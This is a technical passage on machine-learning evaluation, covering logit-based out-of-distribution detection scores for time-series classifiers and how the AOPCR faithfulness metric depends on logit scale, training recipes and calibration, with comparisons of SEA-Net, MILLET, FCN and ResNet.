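Small logits make L low and the energy high, which counts as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The softmax formula gives L = z_c − ln p_c, so L nearly equals the target logit when the network is confident in the target class.

Both scores include the common term that the softmax cancels, so adding 3 to every logit raises the largest logit and L by 3. In the earlier three-class example, the logits (5, 2, 0) have an L of 5.05, and (9, 9, 8) have an L of 9.86. The second series is therefore more familiar by the energy score, although the network gives its first two classes equal probability. This can happen because an input can be both typical of the training data and ambiguous.

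Srinivas and Fleuret interpret the logits as an implicit model of the data, which suggests why this might work. Under that interpretation, exp(L) is the unnormalised density of the input, so an input with a high L is typical. But the implicit model can be poor, as it was in their ordinary ResNet.

Results on images are mixed. *Open Horizons* (2025) compared scores on three networks and found the energy score the most consistent. It reports AUROC, the percentage chance that a score rates a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50. The energy score reached 64.6 on ResNet-50, 70.6 on a small ConvNeXt and 87.5 on CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), the best score depended on the architecture. The highest softmax probability did best on one ResNet, energy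 on MobileNetV3 and the largest logit on a Swin transformer.

*CORE* (2026) describes a weakness that all such scores share. The last layer uses only certain combinations of the features, so an unfamiliar input that produces confident logits looks familiar even if its other features are unusual. For example, by the scaling rule, multiplying a series by ten in a network without constants also multiplies its largest logit by ten. If that logit is positive, the series looks more familiar, even if its readings have become implausible.

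On time series, logit-based scores have mostly done poorly. In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) trained networks on half of the classes in each of 13 multichannel datasets and treated the other half as unfamiliar. They tested eight standard methods, including the energy score but not the largest logit, and concluded that most were unreliable. Methods that model the network's internal features did better. The energy score's AUROC had a correlation of 0.71 with accuracy on the familiar classes, so weak classifiers may partly explain its poor results.

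Lunardi and colleagues did test it in a setting that should be easier. They trained a network on one dataset at a time and treated all the other datasets in the archive as unfamiliar. "Near" datasets contain the same kind of data as the training set, and "far" ones contain another kind. The table shows the AUROC for networks trained with their own method on multichannel data, with some unfamiliar series added during training.

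| Score | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 46.9 | 49.4 |
| Largest logit | 47.4 | 50.0 |
| Energy | 54.3 | 53.9 |
| Similarity to the nearest training series' features | 96.8 | 95.0 |
| Distance from the training classes' features (Mahalanobis++) | 98.2 | 97.4 |

The logit scores performed close to chance, while the distance scores were almost perfect. This is not a fair test of ordinary logits, because the method scales each feature vector to length 1 and computes each logit from the vector's angle to a class prototype. This removes most of the information about magnitude that the largest logit and the energy are supposed to use.

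The high distance scores may also be partly due to how the test was built. Lunardi and colleagues stretch or shorten every unfamiliar series to the length of the training series. Stretching 30 steps to 1,751, for example, would leave long straight segments that are easy to recognise. Gungor and colleagues object more broadly that series from different sources are often easy to tell apart.

Neither study measured how well the largest logit of an ordinary time-series classifier detects unfamiliar input. Until someone does, a low target logit is a reason to inspect a series, but a high one is weak evidence that the series is familiar.

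It helps to keep separate versions of the logits for explaining decisions and for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Subtracting the mean over classes is sensible before explaining a decision, but it removes the common term that could indicate an unfamiliar input. For its energy score, *TriScore* (2026) instead subtracts from each class's logit the average for that class over a set of familiar inputs. This removes fixed differences between classes but keeps a shift that affects all the logits of one series.

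### Series built to have a high logit

Activation maximisation tests the upper end of the logit range by adjusting an input through gradient ascent to raise one class's logit, as Simonyan and colleagues did with photographs. If a high logit guaranteed a typical member of the class, the resulting input should resemble real data.

In a network without constants, multiplying a series that has a positive logit by ever larger numbers raises the logit without limit. Methods that maximize the logit therefore need a penalty on large readings or some other restriction.

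Schlegel, Keim and Sutter (2024), in *Finding the DeepDream for Time Series*, applied the technique to a ResNet with 95% test accuracy on FordA, a two-class dataset of 500-step engine recordings. One version smoothed the series during the ascent but did not limit the logit. Their own version, Sequence Dreaming, aims for a chosen level of activation and penalises large readings and abrupt jumps. The target can be the centre of a class or a level well above the class average.

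They compared the generated series with the training data by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations. They calculated it separately for the network's output activations and the raw readings.

| Distance from the training data | Farthest real series | Ascent without a target | Sequence Dreaming, class centre |
|---|---|---|---|
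| Activations, class 0 | 5.2 | 13.9 | 1.6 |
| Activations, class 1 | 4.6 | 137.7 | 1.3 |
| Readings, class 0 | 55.5 | 653 million | 124 million |
| Readings, class 1 | 33.9 | 75 million | 56 million |

Ascent without a target produced activations so far above those of any real series that Schlegel and colleagues left them out of their plots. When Sequence Dreaming targeted a high activation, the distance in activations was 8.4 for class 0 but only 3.5 for class 1, which is within the range of real series.

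The very large distances in the readings exaggerate the difference. Neighbouring readings in a smooth recording are almost equal, so the training data hardly vary in some directions. If two neighbours usually differ by about 0.001, a difference of 1 counts as roughly 1,000 standard deviations. Schlegel and colleagues doubt that the measure suits raw series. A method that builds series from frequencies, and so better preserves the correlations between readings, had a distance of only 54 for class 1 but 23,842 for class 0.

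Even so, the experiment shows that very high activations can come from series unlike the training data. The energy score would miss these because it flags only low logits. Comparing a new series' logit with the range of logits for training series of the same class would flag both unusually high and unusually low values. It would still miss the series that Sequence Dreaming built for the class centres, because their activations are typical despite their unusual readings.

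## One architecture trained twice, and three architectures compared

Within one network, the logit of a new series can be judged against the range of logits for the training series. Two networks don't share a scale, even if they have the same architecture. Rehman and Mondal showed the effect of this in October 2026, when they trained the same MILLET network in two ways to compare it with their own SEA-Net. They measured AOPCR, which is how much more the target logit falls on average when steps are removed in order of importance than when they are removed at random. It was 4.9 times as high for one version as for the other, but the maps with the higher score were no better at locating the planted features.

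### The same network under two recipes

SEA-Net works like MILLET but has about a tenth as many parameters (41,324 instead of 423,707). Its main version uses top-k pooling. For a fair comparison, Rehman and Mondal retrained MILLET, with InceptionTime and conjunctive pooling, using SEA-Net's training recipe. They also retrained it with Early and colleagues' original recipe, which runs for 1,500 epochs (passes through the training data). The table gives the results on WebTraffic, with standard deviations across runs.

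| Network and recipe | Runs | Accuracy | AOPCR | NDCG@n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILLET, shorter recipe | 4 | 0.888 ± 0.007 | 2.457 ± 0.655 | 0.681 ± 0.013 |
| MILLET, 1,500 epochs | 2 | 0.918 ± 0.002 | 12.060 ± 1.208 | 0.643 ± 0.019 |
| MILLET, 1,500 epochs, original networks | 5 | 0.924 | 12.768 | 0.674 |
| SEA-Net, shorter recipe | 3 | 0.931 ± 0.032 | 2.498 ± 0.149 | 0.765 ± 0.013 |

The rise in AOPCR is far larger than the variation between runs, but the fall in NDCG@n is less certain. Rehman and Mondal point out that the fall is twice the spread, but the lower figure comes from only two runs, and the five original networks averaged 0.674 under the same recipe. All seven networks together average about 0.665, which is only 0.016 below the shorter recipe. Longer training certainly didn't make the maps five times better at locating the features, and it may have made no difference.

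The comparison with the original networks is slightly less reliable than the one between the two retrained versions, because the two groups may have computed AOPCR differently. Rehman and Mondal write that they replace up to 10% of the steps with the series mean, whereas Early and colleagues delete up to half of the steps. However, the retrained and original figures for 1,500 epochs are so close that the two groups probably ran similar code.

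A similar gap appears on the UCR archive, where MILLET's AOPCR averaged 4.553 with the original recipe and 0.812 with the shorter one. The scale of the logits does not explain all of that gap. On the two-class Wine dataset, for example, MILLET's accuracy fell from 82% with the original recipe to 50% with the shorter one, no better than guessing, and its AOPCR fell from 26.96 to 0.03.

### How training enlarges logits

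AOPCR grows in proportion to the logits. Multiplying the logits of the MILLET networks trained with the shorter recipe by 4.9 would raise their average AOPCR from 2.457 to about 12.04 without changing any prediction or map ranking, so NDCG@n would stay the same.

Ordinary training can have much the same effect. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, separate the size of a network's logits from their proportions. If y is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss after multiplying all the logits by s is

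L(s) = ln [1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(−s(z_y − z_k))]

When the network classifies the series correctly, every difference z_y − z_k is positive, so the loss keeps falling toward zero as s grows but never reaches it. Training can therefore keep enlarging the logits long after the predictions have stopped improving. Wei and colleagues trained an image classifier for 200 epochs and found that its logits kept growing, both for the kind of photographs it was trained on and for photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data.

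This growth can make a network overconfident. Take a network with two classes that classifies every training series correctly but only 90% of new series, and suppose that its margin has the same size m on every series. Training pushes m up without limit. On new series, the average loss is

0.9 · ln(1 + exp(−m)) + 0.1 · ln(1 + exp(m))

which is lowest at m = ln 9, or about 2.2. At that margin the network gives its predictions a probability of 0.9, which matches its accuracy. At a margin of 10 it gives them a probability of 0.99995 and is still wrong one time in ten. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the general point that cross-entropy rewards accurate probabilities in principle, but this doesn't guarantee that a trained network will produce them.

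Rehman and Mondal's UCR results are what one would expect from overconfidence. On the 84 datasets that all their models completed, the original, longer recipe gave higher accuracy than the shorter one (0.843 against 0.827) but more than twice the average test loss (1.232 against 0.530). A network can be more accurate and still have a higher loss if it makes its mistakes with very large margins. On WebTraffic, though, the longer recipe lowered the test loss from 0.513 to 0.392, so the higher accuracy there probably justified some of the extra confidence.

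### More than the number of epochs

Rehman and Mondal attribute the 4.9-fold change to the training budget alone, but their two recipes differ in other ways that affect the size of the logits. The shorter one allows up to 400 epochs and stops when performance on held-out series has not improved for 60 epochs. One of the four MILLET runs stopped after 184 epochs and kept the weights from epoch 124. Early and colleagues hold out no series and keep the weights with the lowest training loss, and keeping those weights favours large logits.

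Label smoothing is probably just as important. Instead of training towards a probability of 1 for the correct class, the shorter recipe takes 0.13 of that probability and spreads it over all the classes. With ten classes, the usual form of this rule gives a target of 0.883 for the correct class and 0.013 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest at a margin of

ln(0.883 / 0.013) ≈ 4.2

and rises if the margin grows further. The original recipe has no label smoothing, so the loss has no such minimum. To separate the two causes, someone would have to train MILLET for 1,500 epochs with label smoothing, or for the shorter time without it. Neither result is available.

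The choice of loss can matter even more. The 2026 paper *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* compared networks trained with cross-entropy and with squared error, which penalises a network for missing fixed output values. The cross-entropy networks' logits were about 15 times as large on average.

### Three architectures, two rankings

Rehman and Mondal also trained the fully convolutional network (FCN) and ResNet with the shorter recipe and conjunctive pooling. The table compares their results with those for the class activation maps of Early and colleagues, who trained all three architectures for 1,500 epochs. Each pair of numbers is AOPCR followed by NDCG@n.

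| Architecture | Accuracy, shorter recipe | Maps, shorter recipe | Class activation maps, 1,500 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 0.742 | 3.826 / 0.533 | 12.780 / 0.532 |
| ResNet | 0.772 | 2.952 / 0.554 | 20.995 / 0.582 |
| InceptionTime | 0.888 | 2.457 / 0.681 | 12.470 / 0.707 |

Under the shorter recipe, the architectures rank in opposite orders on AOPCR and NDCG@n. FCN had the highest AOPCR of the 71 models in Rehman and Mondal's main experiments, although only four of those models were less accurate and only two had a lower NDCG@n.

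The shorter-recipe figures come from one run each for FCN and ResNet and four for InceptionTime. InceptionTime's AOPCR ranged from 1.594 to 3.319, so ResNet's 2.952 falls within that range and doesn't show that ResNet really scores higher. FCN's 3.826 is above all four InceptionTime runs. The evidence on location is firmer, because InceptionTime's lowest NDCG@n was 0.665, more than 0.1 above FCN's or ResNet's. The gap between FCN and ResNet is small for single runs, but Early and colleagues found the same order.

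The architectures rank in the same order by NDCG@n under both recipes, but their order by AOPCR changes. FCN has the highest AOPCR under the shorter recipe, while ResNet leads by a wide margin after 1,500 epochs. The recipe may not be the only reason for the change, because Early and colleagues used class activation maps and averaged the outputs of five networks. Under both recipes, choosing an architecture by AOPCR would miss the one whose maps best located the planted features.

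Early and colleagues compared AOPCR across architectures, using individual MILLET networks with conjunctive pooling. On the UCR datasets, AOPCR averaged 6.361 with FCN, 6.438 with ResNet and 4.553 with InceptionTime, the most accurate of the three. They concluded that more complex architectures predict better but are less interpretable. The WebTraffic results don't support this trade-off for locating the decisive steps, because InceptionTime was best there at both classifying the series and locating those steps. On the UCR datasets, where nobody has recorded the decisive steps, InceptionTime's lower AOPCR could reflect worse maps, smaller logits or evidence spread over more of the series.

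### Is a shared recipe enough?

Rehman and Mondal conclude that AOPCR is comparable only within a fixed training budget. They therefore retrained all their baselines and based their claims about explanations on NDCG@n. A shared training recipe removes one large source of error, but their results suggest that it doesn't make AOPCR comparable between networks.

The four MILLET runs with the shorter recipe had the same architecture and data, but their AOPCR still differed by a factor of two:

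| AOPCR | NDCG@n |
|---|---|
| 1.594 | 0.671 |
| 2.120 | 0.692 |
| 2.795 | 0.695 |
| 3.319 | 0.665 |

The run with the highest AOPCR had the lowest NDCG@n. MILLET and SEA-Net had almost the same average AOPCR under this recipe, but SEA-Net's NDCG@n was 0.084 higher.

AOPCR can be right even when it disagrees with NDCG@n, because the steps a network uses may not be the ones the experimenter altered, as in the earlier Cutoff example. FCN may rely on a few steps, some outside the planted window, and its maps may identify those steps well. A high AOPCR and a low NDCG@n would then both be correct.

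NDCG@n also depends partly on classification accuracy. Rehman and Mondal score the map of the predicted class, so when the network is wrong, they compare the window with evidence for a class whose feature may not be in the series. FCN was wrong on 26% of the test series and InceptionTime on 11%, which probably accounts for some of the gap between their NDCG@n scores.

Even if two networks had logits of the same size and perfect maps, their perturbation scores could differ. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, give an example with two linear models that each have four inputs and an output of 1. The inputs contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Removing the inputs in the correct order lowers the outputs as follows:

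| Model | Fall after 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Average fall (AOPC) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence spread out | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Evidence concentrated | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 |

Both maps are exactly right, but the second model scores higher because it relies on fewer inputs. Edin and colleagues found large differences of this kind in trained text classifiers too. On one dataset, the highest AOPC any ranking could achieve averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They identified eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compared AOPC across models.

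Publishing each network's average margin next to its AOPCR would show how much of FCN's lead comes from scale. If FCN's margins were 1.6 times as large as InceptionTime's, they would account for the whole difference between 3.826 and 2.457. Neither paper reports these margins.

### Measures that ignore the size of the logits

A small example shows which remedies work against a pure change of scale. A network has two classes, and the logit of the non-target class is always 0. Three time steps contribute 2, 1 and 1 to the target logit, for a total of 4, and removing a step removes its contribution. The map ranks the steps correctly. We remove one step and then two in the map's order, average the drops, and subtract the average drop for random orders. A second network is identical except that all its logits are five times as large.

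| Measure | First network | Logits five times as large |
|---|---|---|
| AOPCR on the target logit | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| The same calculation on the probability | 0.049 | 0.001 |
| AOPCR divided by the original margin | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Normalised AOPC | 1 | 1 |

NDCG@n doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, but it can't replace AOPCR on data without recorded locations. Another option is to rank several maps of the same network by AOPCR and compare the rankings between networks. This shows whether, say, class activation maps beat SHAP on every architecture, but not which architecture has the better maps. Counting the series on which a map beats a random order also removes the scale. The count doesn't measure the size of the improvement, so a map that is barely better than random on every series gets the highest possible score.

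Probabilities are bounded and unaffected by any term common to all the logits, but large logits saturate them. In the example, the second network's probability stays close to 1 until almost all the evidence has gone, so its score is about 44 times lower than the first network's. Using probabilities can therefore reverse the bias. AOPCR gives the more confident network a higher score when computed on logits, but can give it a lower score when computed on probabilities.

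**Dividing by the original margin** cancels the scale exactly. Cancelling a common term as well requires measuring the fall in the margin, not in the target logit. A series with a very small margin, such as 0.01, can dominate the average, so it is safer to divide the sum of the falls over all series by the sum of the original margins. With more than two classes, the rival should be chosen before perturbing the series and then kept fixed, since the runner-up can change as time steps are removed.

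A related option is to divide by the length of the whole logit vector. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) does this after training to improve confidence estimates, and Wei and colleagues do it during training. This division also removes the scale, but a term common to all the logits changes the vector's length and therefore the result.

None of these divisions corrects for how concentrated the evidence is. Rehman and Mondal used a simpler division, by the original target logit, when they plotted perturbation curves for one series from each of four WebTraffic classes. They compared SEA-Net with MILLET trained by its original recipe, and MILLET still had the larger area on three of the four. Four series are weak evidence, but they suggest that scale may not fully explain why AOPCR and NDCG@n disagree.

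**Normalised AOPC.** Edin and colleagues look for the orders of removal that give the highest and lowest possible AOPC for each network and input, and place the map's score between them:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This corrects for scale and concentration, so both perfect maps in their example would score 1. When they applied it to twelve language models, it changed which ones appeared to have the most faithful explanations. It can't change the order of two maps for the same input and network, because both maps have the same limits.

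The limits are hard to find. Trying every removal order is feasible only for very short inputs, so Edin and colleagues also use a beam search, which builds the order one removal at a time and keeps only the best few candidates. Keeping five candidates on a WebTraffic series of 1,008 steps would still take about 5 million evaluations. Grouping the steps into 42 segments of 24 would reduce this to about 9,000. The search also tests many unnatural series, and the highest value it finds may come from the network's odd response to one of them.

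### Putting networks on a calibrated scale

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's logits by one positive number, the temperature T, chosen to minimize cross-entropy on held-out data. It leaves the predicted classes unchanged. Guo and colleagues proposed it for modern networks in 2017, and *LiST* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted way to correct a trained network's confidence. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) applies it to every model it compares, fitting T on questions that appear in neither the training data nor the reported results.

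For AOPCR, the method correctly removes a pure difference in scale. If one network's logits are five times as large as another's but otherwise identical, its best temperature is also five times as large, so dividing each network's logits by its own temperature makes the two sets equal. The correction can also enlarge logits, which happens when the temperature is below 1. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) found that two classifiers of brain scans were slightly underconfident, with fitted temperatures averaging 0.62. Networks trained with label smoothing might also need a temperature below 1.

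Calibrated logits still depend on accuracy. In the earlier example with equal margins, the best margin is 2.2 for a network that is 90% accurate and 4.6 for one that is 99% accurate. If both networks have perfect maps and equally concentrated evidence, the more accurate one gets about twice the AOPCR. AOPCR may be acceptable as a measure of confident, well-explained predictions, but it doesn't measure the maps alone.

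Small datasets create another problem because a network may make no errors on the held-out data. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows that a lower temperature then always reduces the loss, so the best temperature is zero and the logits grow without limit. This could easily happen in the UCR archive. The Coffee dataset has only 28 training series, and every network for which Rehman and Mondal list individual results classified its test series perfectly. A fixed lower limit on T would prevent division by zero, but AOPCR would then depend on that limit.

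A temperature also transfers poorly between datasets, as *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes, so it has to be fitted separately for each one. It may also transfer poorly to perturbation tests on the same dataset, because it is fitted on intact held-out series, while AOPCR depends on the network's scores for series with many steps missing.

### Retraining every competitor

Retraining all competitors the same way removes known differences in epochs, label smoothing and stopping rules, but results still vary between runs and architectures still differ. AOPCR varies twofold between identically configured MILLET runs, so each network needs several runs. Comparing architectures also requires a measure that doesn't depend on the scale of their logits.

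A shared training recipe can also favour one model over the others. Rehman and Mondal chose their training settings with an automated search and used them for every model. MILLET was 3 percentage points less accurate on WebTraffic with these settings than with its own recipe. Training each network with both the shared recipe and its own would show how much the choice of recipe matters.

SEA-Net still leads in locating features after this check. Its average NDCG@n of 0.765 is higher than MILLET's under either recipe and higher than the 0.694 of Early and colleagues' five-network ensemble. A controlled comparison also supports its pooling method. With the rest of the network unchanged, averaging only the top tenth of the steps instead of all of them raised NDCG@n from 0.719 to 0.778 on one version of the network and from 0.733 to 0.765 on another. But Rehman and Mondal also used WebTraffic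 to design SEA-Net, so its advantage could be smaller on a new dataset with recorded feature locations. On the UCR archive, where they could compare only accuracy and AOPCR, SEA-Net's average accuracy was 0.810, below MILLET's 0.827 with the same recipe.
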